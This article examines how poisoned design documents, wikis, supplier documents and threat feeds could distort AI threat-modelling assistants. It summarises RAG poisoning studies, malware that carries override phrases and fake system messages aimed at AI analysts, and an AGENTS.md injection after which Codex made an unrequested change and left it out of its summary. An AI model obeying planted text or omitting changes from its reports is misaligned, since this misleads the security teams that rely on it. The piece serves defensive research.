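# Poisoned context documents and AI-generated threat models

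## Threat modelling and the AI tools that assist with it

Threat modelling means examining a system's design, usually a piece of software, to work out how someone could attack it and how to respond. The resulting threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong, how serious each possibility is and what the system's owners do about it. Security teams have traditionally written threat models by hand, using design documents, diagrams and conversations with engineers. Since about 2023, some have also used threat-modelling assistants, tools in which a large language model drafts or revises the threat model from material that a user or another program supplies.

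These tools depend on context documents, which are any text, diagrams or records placed in the model's input as background for the analysis. A poisoned document is one that someone has written or altered to distort that analysis. The resulting threat model might list a protection that the system lacks, or omit the most important attack. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisons a threat-modelling assistant's inputs and measures the effect on the threat model it produces. The case for concern is therefore based on how the tools work and on experiments with the most similar tools, AI code reviewers and document generators.

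### Four questions about an invoice service

Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, refined four questions between 2006 and 2014 that now organise much of threat modelling practice. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains the wording of each. The questions are easiest to follow when applied to a system, so this section uses an invented service to which customers upload invoices as PDF files. Customers log in through a web front end, and an identity service checks who they are. An upload API, the interface that accepts the files, puts each PDF in a file store. A background program, the parsing worker, opens each stored file and extracts the payee, date and amount. The company's staff handle disputes through an admin console.

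Threat modellers usually answer "What are we working on?" by describing the system in a data-flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues on Microsoft's method, builds these diagrams from four kinds of element: processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases), data flows (data in motion) and interactors (the people and outside systems at the edges). It then adds trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust.

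The invoice service has an obvious trust boundary between the customer's browser and the company's servers. Another boundary, between the file store and the parsing worker, is easy to miss. The company owns both components, but a customer wrote the contents of every PDF, so the worker's input is no more trustworthy than the upload API's. If a diagram omits this boundary, the worker looks like a harmless internal component.

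Hernan and colleagues run into the same difficulty in their worked example, a system that collects sales files over the internet and writes results to a database. They give the internet-facing flow more attention than the flow into the database, which never leaves the trusted area. They then notice that this assumes the database is on the same machine. If it is on a different one, the flow into it probably faces much the same threats as the internet-facing flow. Where the analyst looks hardest therefore depends on a fact about deployment that nobody had written down. They write of the data-flow diagram (DFD), "Getting the DFD right is key to getting the threat model right." People do accept bad diagrams. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, recalls a student who judged a diagram drawn by a language model "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries, which the class had already discussed.

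To answer "What can go wrong?", many analysts use STRIDE, a checklist from a 1999 paper by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg at Microsoft. The letters stand for six types of threat, which Microsoft defines roughly as follows. Spoofing is using someone else's identity. Tampering is changing data maliciously. Repudiation is doing something and then denying it when nobody can prove otherwise. Information disclosure is exposing data to people who should not have it. Denial of service is making the system unavailable to its proper users. Elevation of privilege is gaining powers beyond those the system granted.

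Hernan and colleagues apply the list element by element. A process is open to all six types. Data stores and data flows are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and interactors to spoofing and repudiation. The invoice service has five processes and one data store, which makes 33 combinations to consider before anyone counts the data flows or the people. Most lead nowhere interesting. A sound analysis of this invented service ends with twelve threats worth recording:

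| No. | Component | STRIDE category | Threat | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parsing worker | Elevation of privilege | A malicious PDF exploits a flaw in the parsing library and takes over the worker | Critical |
| 2 | Parsing worker | Denial of service | An abnormally complex PDF ties up the worker and halts processing | Medium |
| 3 | Parsing worker | Information disclosure | A PDF that refers to outside resources makes the worker reveal internal addresses | Medium |
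| 4 | Upload API | Spoofing | An attacker uploads invoices with a customer's stolen session token | High |
| 5 | Upload API | Tampering | A customer changes the account number in a request, and the invoice lands in another account | High |
| 6 | Upload API | Denial of service | A flood of uploads fills the queue | Medium |
| 7 | File store | Information disclosure | Loose permissions let one customer read another's invoices | High |
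| 8 | File store | Tampering | Someone with write access changes the bank details on a stored invoice | High |
| 9 | Identity service | Spoofing | An attacker logs in with passwords leaked from another site | Medium |
| 10 | Admin console | Elevation of privilege | The console checks that a user has logged in but not that the user is staff | High |
| 11 | Admin console | Repudiation | An employee deletes an invoice, and no log shows who did it | Medium |
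| 12 | Web front end | Information disclosure | Error pages reveal software versions | Low |

Threat 1 is the worst because one bad file could expose every customer's invoices. The worker can read the whole file store, and it runs without a sandbox, a restricted environment that would limit the damage a hijacked program could do.

Shostack lists four responses to the question "What are we going to do about it?" A team can mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. For threat 1, the company could mitigate the risk by putting the worker in a sandbox and giving it access to one file at a time. To eliminate the risk, the company would have to refuse PDFs.

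The last question, "Did we do a good job?", is hard to answer. Hernan and colleagues conceded in 2006 that the field had no well-established way to measure a threat model's quality, and this has not changed much. In *Auspex*, Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant built at the bank JPMorganChase. They had expert-written threat models for all eight of their test systems but could not use them as an answer key because the experts' practices varied too much. Without an answer key, reviewers will have trouble noticing when a threat model is slightly wrong.

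### What the model has to work with

A language model's context is all the input it has when it produces an answer, including the tool developer's instructions, the user's request, and any documents the user or the tool has added. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text. Training gives the model a great deal of general knowledge about attacks, but no knowledge of a private system whose documents never left the company.

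Without context about the company, a request for "threats to a web service that accepts PDF invoices" yields a generic list. A current model would very likely include malicious PDFs, since flaws in PDF software are common knowledge. But whether that threat is critical or moderate depends on whether the company's PDF-processing worker can read the whole file store, which library it uses and whether it runs in a sandbox. Unless the context supplies these details, the model can only guess at them or leave them out.

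Suppose the company's assistant loads five context documents:

- a design page on the company wiki, which sets out the six components and what each may access;
- a data-flow diagram, saved as an image, with both trust boundaries marked;
- the README file in the parsing worker's code repository, which names the PDF library and its version;
- a ticket in which the operations team recorded how it deployed the worker;
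- an extract from a public vulnerability feed, listing known flaws in that library.

All five are accurate to begin with. None mentions a sandbox, because there is none.

Five documents fit easily into a model's input, but a large organisation has thousands. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates the choice among them by searching a document store for relevant passages and adding them to the model's input. *Facilitating Threat Modeling by Leveraging Large Language Models* (Elsharef, Zeng and Gu, 2024) describes an early RAG program for threat modelling. The program cut design documents into passages of 500 characters, with an overlap of 20, and turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It stored the embeddings in a database. For each question, it looked up the passages with embeddings most similar to the question's and passed them to the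 model.

They built a second pipeline for known software flaws. It extracted keywords from a design document, searched for them in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's register of such flaws, and stored the matches in the same kind of database for retrieval. Depending on the document, the search returned from 1,000 to more than 36,000 of the register's 231,000 entries. The design document's vocabulary therefore determined which flaws the model could take into account. If the invoice company's documents never named the PDF library, this kind of search would probably miss the entries that matter for threat 1.

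Elsharef and colleagues put 72 questions to the system, six for each of twelve documents, and two people judged the answers. Answers produced with retrieval were more concise and had more useful content than those from the model alone. They give an example of an answer that was rejected for being too general. Their model was Llama 2, from 2023, so the quality of its answers is weak evidence of how well present tools perform. Retrieval is still needed, because even a better model lacks information about how a private company deployed its software.

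### From documents to a draft

An assistant works in roughly five steps: it collects the material, describes the system, lists threats, scores them and proposes mitigations. In Auspex, the best-documented case, a user starts by uploading an architecture diagram, typing a description or supplying the entry from an official system record.

The model first writes a long architecture description from a diagram, covering components, entry points, data flows, security boundaries and outside dependencies. It then condenses this description into application details, uses both texts to identify the features that matter most for security, and uses all three to list the components in scope. Each of the four steps has its own prompt. Crossman and colleagues call the combined result the solution description.

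The user then chooses a role for the model, such as experienced threat modeller or cloud security analyst, and the model lists threat scenarios based on the solution description. It produced 28 to 35 scenarios for each of the eight banking systems in the evaluation. Further prompts have the model assign STRIDE categories to every scenario and mark whether it endangers confidentiality, integrity or availability (CIA). In slightly simplified notation, the output is a matrix, TM = [TS, CIA(TS), STRIDE(TS)], where TS is the list of threats and each other column is a function of that list. Auspex can add more columns, including mitigations. The whole process takes minutes, whereas the bank's researchers say manual work takes weeks or months.

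The matrix in that evaluation had no severity scores. Other assistants add them with DREAD, which rates each threat on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. These ratings are judgements about the particular system, so they depend on the context as much as the list of threats does.

Auspex's second stage works from the solution description and does not go back to the diagram. If the description wrongly places the parsing worker in a sandbox, every later prompt starts from that error, and the threats, labels and mitigations can be consistent with one another but wrong about the system. However, Crossman and colleagues let users view and edit each intermediate text, which gives an attentive user several chances to notice the error.

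### What current tools load

STRIDE GPT, an open-source assistant (latest listed version 0.20), accepts a written description, a code repository, an image of the architecture or a diagram drawn in its built-in editor. It extracts the components, connections and trust boundaries directly from a drawn diagram. It can also generate a data-flow diagram for users to correct and confirm, which it then inserts into later prompts as the "authoritative system model". A mistake in that diagram presumably outweighs a correct statement elsewhere. Organisations that run their own copy can add descriptions of their security controls and standards to the prompts. These descriptions make the drafts more specific, but they also add claims to the context that protections exist.

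For whole codebases, STRIDE GPT uses a planning step that surveys the repository and divides it into subsystems. The model then reads files in each subsystem, and a final pass combines the findings. The release notes for version 0.20 describe a bug that involved no attacker but shows how much the tool depends on context. The planner had been receiving an alphabetical sample of the important files, so a directory early in the alphabet could use up the whole allowance. In a run on crAPI, a practice application with deliberate security holes, the plan left out two of its six services, and the tool still reported the run as complete. The same release added a check that compares the code the model quotes for each threat with the file on disk and flags any quotation it cannot find. The check cannot detect threats that the model leaves out, because they have no quotations to compare.

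*AegisShield* (Grofsky, 2025) extends STRIDE GPT's code with outside data feeds, for small organisations that lack security specialists. According to the project's documentation, *Threat Modeling*, the prompt includes the user's account of the application type, authentication methods, industry, kinds of sensitive data and exposure to the internet, along with a free-text description. The tool adds NVD entries for the technologies in use and reports from AlienVault's Open Threat Exchange, a threat intelligence feed. By default it requests three threats in each STRIDE category, so a run returns 18 regardless of the system's complexity. Each threat lists its assumptions, such as that a developer has stored access keys in plain text, and the documentation advises users to check these against their real environment. The documentation still names GPT-4o as the underlying model, although STRIDE GPT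 dropped GPT-4o as deprecated in version 0.15.

Commercial products now connect directly to companies' document stores. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS (2026), announced a public preview of threat modelling in its AWS Security Agent on June 17. AWS's *Document history*, with entries up to August 18, lists no general release. According to AWS's *Create a threat model*, the tool accepts two kinds of input. "Scope docs" are design documents, which users can upload as files or select from Confluence, a widely used company wiki. "Sources" are code repositories. If users provide only code, the tool models the system as built. If they provide both, it takes the focus of the analysis from the design documents and uses the code to understand the existing system. A wiki page can therefore steer the analysis even when the tool has the code. The tool produces a list of threats with severity levels,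 STRIDE categories and recommendations, and a system overview that includes the system's purpose, capabilities and design intent.

AWS does not list tickets or messages as inputs for threat modelling, but related products use similar material. The Security Agent is now part of a larger suite, AWS Continuum, which includes a penetration-testing tool that simulates attacks on running applications. AWS says this tool learns from design documents, infrastructure code and user stories. User stories are short statements of what a feature should do, and teams often keep them in a ticket tracker. Help Net Security's *AWS Continuum brings AI models to code vulnerability management* reports that Continuum also draws on communications and business priorities.

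Finished threat models can become context for later analyses. AWS suggests supplying earlier threat models as additional background for its design review, a separate feature that checks designs against an organisation's security requirements. If the invoice company supplied a draft that had lost threat 1, the omission would carry over into the material for the next analysis.

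## Who can alter the documents an assistant reads

The invoice company's five context documents have different authors and different controls on editing. A second engineer normally has to approve a change to the README file, but edits to the wiki page need no approval. The table gives the usual arrangement for each kind of source an assistant might load, though individual companies can be stricter or laxer.

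| Source | Who can normally write to it | Who reviews changes | Does the assistant load it automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository files, including READMEs | Developers with write access; on a public project, anyone can propose a change | Usually another developer, before the change takes effect | Yes, once a user points the tool at the repository |
| Agent instruction files | The same people, plus any program that runs during the build | Another developer, unless a program creates the file | Yes, in many coding agents |
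| Pull-request descriptions | Whoever proposes the change | Nobody has to approve the wording | Not in STRIDE GPT, AegisShield or AWS's threat modelling |
| Wiki pages | Often anyone who can add pages to that part of the wiki | Nobody beforehand; a reader can reverse an edit later | After a user selects the page, or through RAG over the wiki |
| Tickets | Most employees, and sometimes customers | Nobody beforehand | Only if the company connects its ticket tracker |
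| Supplier specifications | The supplier | The supplier's own staff | No, a user uploads them |
| Documentation of third-party code | The code's maintainers | The maintainers | If a copy sits in the repository, or if the tool searches the web |
| Public threat-intelligence feeds | On an open feed, anyone who registers | Other members, after publication | Yes, in AegisShield |
| Earlier threat models | The security team, the assistant, and anyone with edit rights where the team stores them | The security team | Yes, in some tools |

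### How well each source is guarded

Repository files are the best protected, because many teams require a second developer's approval before a change merges into the main copy. But teams set up that approval for code, and a reviewer who checks every line of a change to the upload API may approve a new sentence in a README with little scrutiny. STRIDE GPT analyses the README along with other key files when given a repository's address. In its latest version, the tools the model uses to read a codebase are blocked from opening version-control metadata, because STRIDE GPT's developers found that credentials can end up there. Those tools therefore cannot show the model who wrote a file.

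Agent instruction files, often named AGENTS.md, are a newer kind of repository file in which developers describe a project's structure and conventions for AI coding tools. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, treats them as trusted context by design, according to NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, built a malicious software library that wrote such a file during a project's build. No developer had added the file, so no reviewer had seen it. Codex followed it, changed the program in a way the user had not requested, and left the change out of its summary for reviewers. If a company had a coding agent draft its threat models, such a file would be in the model's context before anyone asked a question.

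A pull request is a proposal to merge a change, and its author also writes its description. Reviewers can approve the code without correcting the description. The threat-modelling assistants covered so far do not list these descriptions as inputs, but related tools may read them in a repository's history. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* introduced Codex Security, a scanner that builds a threat model of a repository. OpenAI says the scanner then reviews merged commits and the repository's history. Some teams copy each pull request's description into that history when they merge.

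Wikis are much less protected. Confluence pages are open to viewing and editing by default, according to Atlassian's *Confluence permissions structure*. Administrators control access to each "space", or section of the wiki, and Atlassian's *Space Permissions Overview* explains that permission to add pages also lets a user edit existing ones, unless someone has restricted them. Revoking a person's permission may not remove their access, because they keep it if any group they belong to still has it. The main safeguard Atlassian describes is a change history, which lets people see who changed what and undo it. But someone has to notice a bad edit before they can undo it, and an assistant that loads the page before then will read the altered version. Tickets have much the same weakness, and many support desks turn customers' messages into tickets automatically, so some of the text in an internal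 tracker may come from outside the organization.

The company cannot control how a supplier edits a specification or how volunteers document a library. OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex system card* counts documentation, along with websites and search results, as untrusted text. Users can also carry such text past a company's defences themselves. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, simulated a user who attached a collection of social media posts to a coding assistant and asked for a program to analyse them. One post contained a hidden instruction, meaning text in a document that tells the model what to do, and the assistant put a backdoor in the program. The simulated attacker did not need to access the user's systems or know which programming language the user would choose.

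AegisShield adds data from the Open Threat Exchange feed to its prompts. According to LevelBlue's *Open Threat Exchange User Guide* (2024), anyone can register with an email address and publish a "pulse", a report on a threat with indicators such as suspicious internet addresses. More than 100,000 participants contribute over 19 million indicators a day. Other members can vote on a pulse, comment on it or suggest edits only after it is published. By default, a person who logs in sees only pulses from LevelBlue's own researchers and from contributors they follow, but a program that searches the whole feed would need its own filter. The National Vulnerability Database is harder to write to because its entries start as records from authorised organisations, but many of these are software suppliers describing flaws in their own products.

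An assistant may itself have written the earlier threat models it reads. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* explains that Codex Security drafts a threat model from the code and then uses it as context for later scans. Users can edit the draft, and some copy it into a chat with Codex, revise it there and paste it back. If a false statement is introduced at any of these steps, the next scan will use it as context, and it will appear to have the security team's approval. Some threat models are also ordinary repository files. A list by andrew (2025), *threat model files and documentation found in public github repos*, includes those of Jaeger and Backstage, two widely used open-source projects. Anyone can propose a change to such a file, and an assistant that surveys the repository may well read it.

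### Four attackers and the invoice service

An outsider can influence only one of the company's five documents by publishing: the extract from the vulnerability feed, and only if the feed accepts contributions from strangers. If the assistant also searches the web, the outsider can add articles about the PDF library. The outsider can't say anything believable about how this company deployed its parsing worker, so the most useful lie is a general one, such as that a known flaw in the library affects only obsolete operating systems. A model that relied on this claim might give a lower severity rating to threat 1, the malicious PDF that takes over the worker.

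Suppliers are better placed, since the maintainers of the PDF library write its documentation, its release notes and often the first public account of any flaw in it. If the documentation falsely stated that the library opens every file in an isolated process, that would bear directly on threat 1 for every company that uses the library. A dishonest supplier or someone who had stolen a maintainer's account could write this.

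An outside contributor can propose changes but not approve them. For the invoice company, this might be a contractor who works on the parsing worker or a volunteer on one of its open-source components. Either can write anything in a pull-request description, but a reviewer has to approve changes to the README. Once a false sentence is merged there, it sits beside the code, where both people and models have reason to treat it as accurate.

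An insider, or someone using an employee's stolen account, can often edit the design page, replace the image of the data-flow diagram and add a note to the operations ticket. This attacker may also know the system well enough to choose an effective lie. One sentence saying that the worker runs in a sandbox would be enough, and the attacker could repeat the claim in all three places. In general, the more open a source is to strangers, the less those strangers know about the system.

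### What a planted passage has to do

The company's assistant loads all five documents every time, so a false passage in any of them always reaches the model. With RAG, the retriever first has to select the passage over others. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) described the problem as two conditions, and most later work starts from that account.

For a question Q, the retriever gives each stored text T a similarity score, Sim(f(Q), g(T)), where f and g turn the question and the text into embeddings. It passes the k highest-scoring texts to the model. A planted text meets the retrieval condition if it is among those k. It meets the generation condition if the model, given only that text as context, produces the answer the attacker wants. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text that meets the generation condition would probably also produce that answer when other texts surround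 it.

The two conditions, being retrieved and producing the false answer, can conflict. A text identical to the question would get an excellent similarity score but assert nothing. PoisonedRAG therefore joins two pieces of text, one that resembles the question and one that states the false answer. In the paper's best-known result, planting five texts for each question in a database of 2,681,468 texts produced the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time, without access to the retriever or the model. PoisonedRAG lists Wikipedia editors, owners of malicious websites and insiders at companies with private databases as possible attackers.

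Later tests make the 97% look like a best case for the attacker, partly because the attackers knew the exact question. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, tried PoisonedRAG on unforeseen questions about the same topic. With 10,000 documents in the store, at least one planted document reached the model for 90.8% of those questions. With 100,000, the figure fell to 9.6% because more genuine documents on the topic competed for the same places. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a separate reproduction in which the attack became less successful as the store grew from tens of documents to just over a thousand.

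Ordinary document processing can also weaken these attacks. When a RAG system splits up a document, it can cut the planted text in two. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, found that this sharply weakened earlier attacks and that rewording the question could halve the remaining success rate. They then built a stronger attack by training a small language model to write planted texts that survive cutting and rewording. It succeeded 88% of the time on a set of questions about Harry Potter, against 54% for the best earlier method. Chen and colleagues also built a stronger attack, in which the attacker only publishes documents and hopes that the target collects them. It succeeded 31% of the time with unforeseen questions and two million documents. Defenders therefore cannot count on new attacks being as fragile as the early ones.

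The other problem with PoisonedRAG is that it planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so the attacker could supply everything the model saw. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) planted only one document per question and let the model see genuine passages as well. The test covered 921 factual questions and 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. Korn compared a plain false passage with an optimised one, which closely matched the question and described the true answer as outdated. The optimised passage reached the model almost every time.

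| System | Plain passage reached the model | Plain passage misled the system, once there | Optimised passage misled the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG: one search, ten passages | 61.5% | 52.1% | 83.0% |
| Agentic RAG: the model runs its own searches | 61.5% | 17.1% | 45.9% |
| Debate: one model instance per passage | 61.5% | 53.2% | 51.9% |
| Recursive: the model writes code to sift about 2,600 passages | 94.5% | 18.9% | 27.0% |

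The debate system's figures are hard to interpret because it failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack. The gap between basic and agentic RAG is more informative because the two used the same model and were almost equally accurate on clean data. An assistant that looks for corroboration is much harder to mislead than one that reads only the results of a single search.

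These experiments used general-knowledge questions, and threat modelling differs in ways that mostly favour the attacker. Korn kept only questions for which a search found correct evidence, so a true passage was there to contradict the false one. In a company's own documents, people seldom write down the protections they have not built, so nothing would contradict a false claim that the parsing worker has a sandbox. The model also cannot fall back on general knowledge, which it might use to answer a question from Wikipedia. The attacker can sometimes foresee the questions, because STRIDE GPT's code is public and Grofsky prints AegisShield's prompts in an appendix.

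Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, separate answers that mention the planted claim from answers that endorse it, and find that the choice of criterion can change which defence looks best. In a draft threat model, "The design page describes a sandbox; confirm that it exists" is a useful line, but the attacker wants the draft to list the sandbox as a working protection.

### Malware written for AI analysts

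Attackers have begun writing text aimed at AI security tools. The known cases come from malware analysis, where language models help work out what a suspicious program does.

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a program to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files for malware. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the program contained a plain English passage telling any AI model that read the code to disregard its instructions and report that it had found no malware. The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the passage and continued the analysis. The program looked half-finished, and Check Point Research could only guess why its author had included the text. The researchers expected more and better attempts.

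A more elaborate one appeared a year later. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a program for Apple computers that steals browser data and passwords and gives its operator remote control. The researchers, who work for the security company SentinelOne, link it with high confidence to a group of attackers aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages, formatted to look like part of an AI analysis tool's own prompt. They report expired sessions, full disks and repeated failures, apparently to make the model abandon, shorten or refuse the analysis.

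SentinelLABS reports no test of the messages against any model, so it is unknown whether they work. VirusTotal's static scanners had not detected the file when the post appeared, but that is not evidence that the messages fooled an AI tool. The post also mentions two other malicious programs, Hades and Shai-Hulud, that carry simpler text meant to disrupt AI analysis.

All of these cases show intent, and Gaslight suggests that capable attackers now think the effort is worthwhile. But they are weak evidence of how well an attack on threat modelling would work. A malware author writes the whole file under analysis, while an attacker who wants to distort a threat model usually controls one document among many. The goals also differ. A security team would easily notice an analysis that stopped halfway and run it again, so an attacker who wants to distort a threat model needs the draft to look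 finished. The attacker may achieve this with a false statement, without including any instruction.

### Why not attack the system directly?

Someone who can edit a company's internal documents may be able to do more harm in other ways with the same access. An engineer who can change the parsing worker's code could plant a flaw in it, which is quicker and more reliable than adding a false claim to a wiki page and hoping an assistant repeats it.

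OpenAI made this argument after NVIDIA reported the attack through AGENTS.md in July 2025. It concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond what a malicious library already posed, and planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment, since the library could already run code inside the project. The same reasoning applies to the engineer in the example and to anyone who has stolen an administrator's account. A poisoned document would at most help the account thief discourage people from looking in the right place.

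The argument fails where permission to edit a document is easier to get than permission to change the system, and in many companies it is much easier. A customer support agent at the invoice company may be able to edit the design page under Confluence's defaults, but cannot change the worker's code or settings. Suppose the agent adds a sentence about a sandbox, the assistant repeats it, and the team decides that threat 1 needs no further work. The worker stays exposed, and any customer can exploit it by uploading a malicious PDF. If someone finds the sentence, it looks like an honest documentation mistake, an excuse that would be harder to make for malicious code.

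This route is slow, and it works only if the team runs the assistant after the edit, believes the draft and leaves the weakness open long enough for the attacker to exploit it. An attacker with a more direct option would normally use that instead.

Many outsiders and suppliers, by contrast, have no access to the company's systems that they could use instead of poisoning a document. An outsider can easily publish a report, but can achieve less with it without knowing the details of the company's deployment. A supplier is better placed, because the company's own staff give its documentation to the assistant and the company may have no other account of how the product works.

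## Hidden instructions and false statements

When the customer support agent adds a sentence about a sandbox to the invoice company's design page, the assistant reads it as a fact about the parsing worker and drafts the threat model as usual. An attacker with the same access could instead add an instruction to leave the parsing worker out. Either edit can keep threat 1 from getting the attention it needs, but a defence that stops one may not stop the other.

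A hidden instruction is meant to change what the model does. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) treats this as a problem of authority. A user gives an AI agent a task, and the agent reads external content to carry it out. An attacker controls part of that content. The user has authorised the agent to use the content as information, but nobody has authorised the agent to take tasks from it. Indirect prompt injection succeeds when the attacker's part changes the agent's behaviour anyway.

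A false statement changes the information the model works from but does not change G, so the model does its job correctly from a wrong premise. The company's security team asked for a threat model based on five documents. If one of them falsely describes a sandbox, a draft that says the worker has a sandbox is still faithful to the request.

### What a filter can look for

Many defences against injection scan documents for commands before the main model reads them. These filters can detect hidden instructions because such instructions usually address the reader as an AI, call for an action, or refer to the prompt, and a design page rarely needs wording of this kind. Attackers can disguise the wording, so a filter will miss some instructions.

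Models also seem to represent the difference between instructions and data internally. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) told the two apart using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes still worked after the researchers changed the content and format of the text. Using this signal as a defence was harder. Edits to the model's internal activity made attacks less successful at some positions in the text but had little effect at others.

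A false statement may have none of these features. "The parsing worker runs in a sandbox" is false at the invoice company, but it could be true at another company, and it would become true here if the engineers built a sandbox. No filter that checks only the text can distinguish these cases, because the difference is in the deployed system. Such a filter could flag every claim that a protection exists, but it would then flag much of any good design document.

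### Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose the company's data-flow diagram is two years old and shows a sandbox that the operations team has since removed. The diagram contains a false statement, but it is not poisoned because nobody meant to mislead anyone. If an insider had replaced the current diagram with this one to hide threat 1, it would be poisoned. Even if another document gives the current facts, the draft may still be wrong. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on contradictions within the supplied material and found that they consistently favoured evidence that came earlier. Which version the draft repeats may therefore depend partly on the order in which the tool loads its files.

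A supplier's exaggeration is harder to judge. An advertisement that the PDF library "handles untrusted files safely" is ordinary marketing rather than poisoning, because the claim is too vague to be plainly false and its purpose is to win customers. It is poisoning if the supplier invents a specific protection in a document meant for customers' security reviews. Many supplier documents fall between these two cases, and outsiders can rarely establish what the author intended.

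A description can also mislead the model without instructions or false statements, by leaving out a relevant fact. The operations ticket might accurately describe the parsing worker's separate user account, memory limit and automatic updates, but omit that the account can read the whole file store. The model could then conclude that the worker is well contained and give threat 1 a lower severity. This is poisoning if the author left the fact out to produce that conclusion.

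A note might record that the security team reviewed the PDF flaw last year and closed the finding. If no such review took place, the note is a false statement about past work rather than about the system's design. It contains no instruction, but it can have the same effect as an instruction to skip the flaw, because a sensible reader who sees a closed finding moves on to something else. Current models may be too ready to trust such a note. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the safety documentation for two models from the AI company Anthropic, describes accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1. A claim of authorisation differs from a claim of prior review, but accepting either means trusting an approval that the model can't check.

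Some text is both an instruction and a statement. An example is a note that an earlier description of the worker was wrong and that the model should use a new one. Engineers often write honest corrections like this, such as a note above an old diagram telling readers to rely on the table below it. A filter that removed all such notes would remove some of the most useful text in the file. If the correction is deliberately false, the document is poisoned, and the attack both instructs and misinforms the model.

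An assistant that resists hidden commands can still treat other hidden text as part of its task. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave the AI assistants Claude and Codex an algebra quiz as a PDF. The printed page showed five questions and an optional challenge, but the file's invisible text layer also included a sixth question, a request that the solver identify its provider and version, and a request involving a cryptographic signature. Neither assistant visibly complied with the two requests, but both solved the sixth question, noting that it did not appear on the printed page. Howard ran each assistant only once on each version of the quiz, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often. An extra component or requirement hidden in a design document's text layer might enter a threat model in the same way.

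A wrong diagram makes the draft equally wrong, and leaves the parsing worker equally exposed, whether an engineer forgot to update it or swapped it to hide a weakness. The company needs to know which happened to decide whether to remind the engineer or investigate them. Intent also affects which errors a team should expect. Honest mistakes can fall anywhere, and some only waste time by causing false alarms. An attacker can choose the one claim that hides the worst threat, so a company's experience with careless documentation is a poor guide to the damage a deliberate error could do.

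### An experiment with compliance documents

In the absence of an experiment on threat-modelling assistants, one of the closest substitutes is a study of AI systems that turn industrial source documents into structured records. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, chose six such tasks:

- convert a product datasheet into a standard digital record;
- summarise a chemical's hazards from a supplier's safety sheet;
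- write maintenance orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes;
- extract the terms of suppliers' quotes;
- write quality-control reports from inspectors' notes;
- classify goods for customs and flag restricted substances.

Five models each generated one synthetic source document per task from a template, and the researchers corrected the documents by hand to make them realistic. The models, which also did the tasks, were GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model, and three small models with downloadable weights (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B). The researchers inserted malicious text either at a random place in the source document or at the end of the prompt. They used five kinds of payload (the change the text demanded).

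| Payload | What the planted text demanded | Success rate, lowest to highest task | Success rate against Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsify | Replace true information with false | 74–97% | 45% |
| Suppress | Leave out information that belongs in the record | 27–78% | 5% |
| Break the schema | Use a different format from the required one | 61–71% | 1% |
| Exfiltrate | Reveal information that should stay out of the record | 61–71% | 2% |
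| Override | Ignore part of the task and do something else | 36–58% | 0% |

Injection succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). Falsification was the most successful payload in every task. Its success rate was lowest in procurement and highest in predictive maintenance. Success rates varied far more between models than between tasks. Attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against Qwen, 85.5% against Llama, 83.8% against Mistral, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet. Falsification succeeded against GPT-4o in every trial, although that model resisted 70% of the overrides.

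The suppression results matter for threat modelling because an attacker would want some threats left out. Suppression succeeded in 27% of maintenance trials and 78% of quality-control trials. Watson and colleagues suggest that missing information may be more noticeable in some tasks than in others. Nobody knows which task threat modelling would resemble. The higher rate may apply, since a threat model, like a quality-control report, is a list of problems whose correct length the reader doesn't know in advance, but this is only an analogy.

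The headline rate overstates what someone could do by editing a document. The researchers put half of the attacks at the end of the prompt, where someone who can edit only a wiki page can't write. Those attacks succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for attacks inside the source document. The scoring may also have inflated the rate, because the researchers searched each output for words or values that would indicate a successful attack. In one procurement trial, Claude Sonnet kept the true price and warned that the document contained an instruction to change it to one cent. A search for the false price could count that warning as a successful attack. Dahal and Xiong describe this confusion between mentioning a claim and endorsing it.

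Two inconsistencies also make the paper harder to interpret. Its stated design, with three wordings of each payload, gives 4,500 injection trials, whereas the figure of 3,000 would fit two wordings. It also lists the Claude model as 4.6 Sonnet but calls it Sonnet 5 in the results. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is considerably better than Sonnet 4.6 at resisting prompt injection, so if the researchers tested the older model, the 45% falsification rate is weaker evidence about the models available in late 2026.

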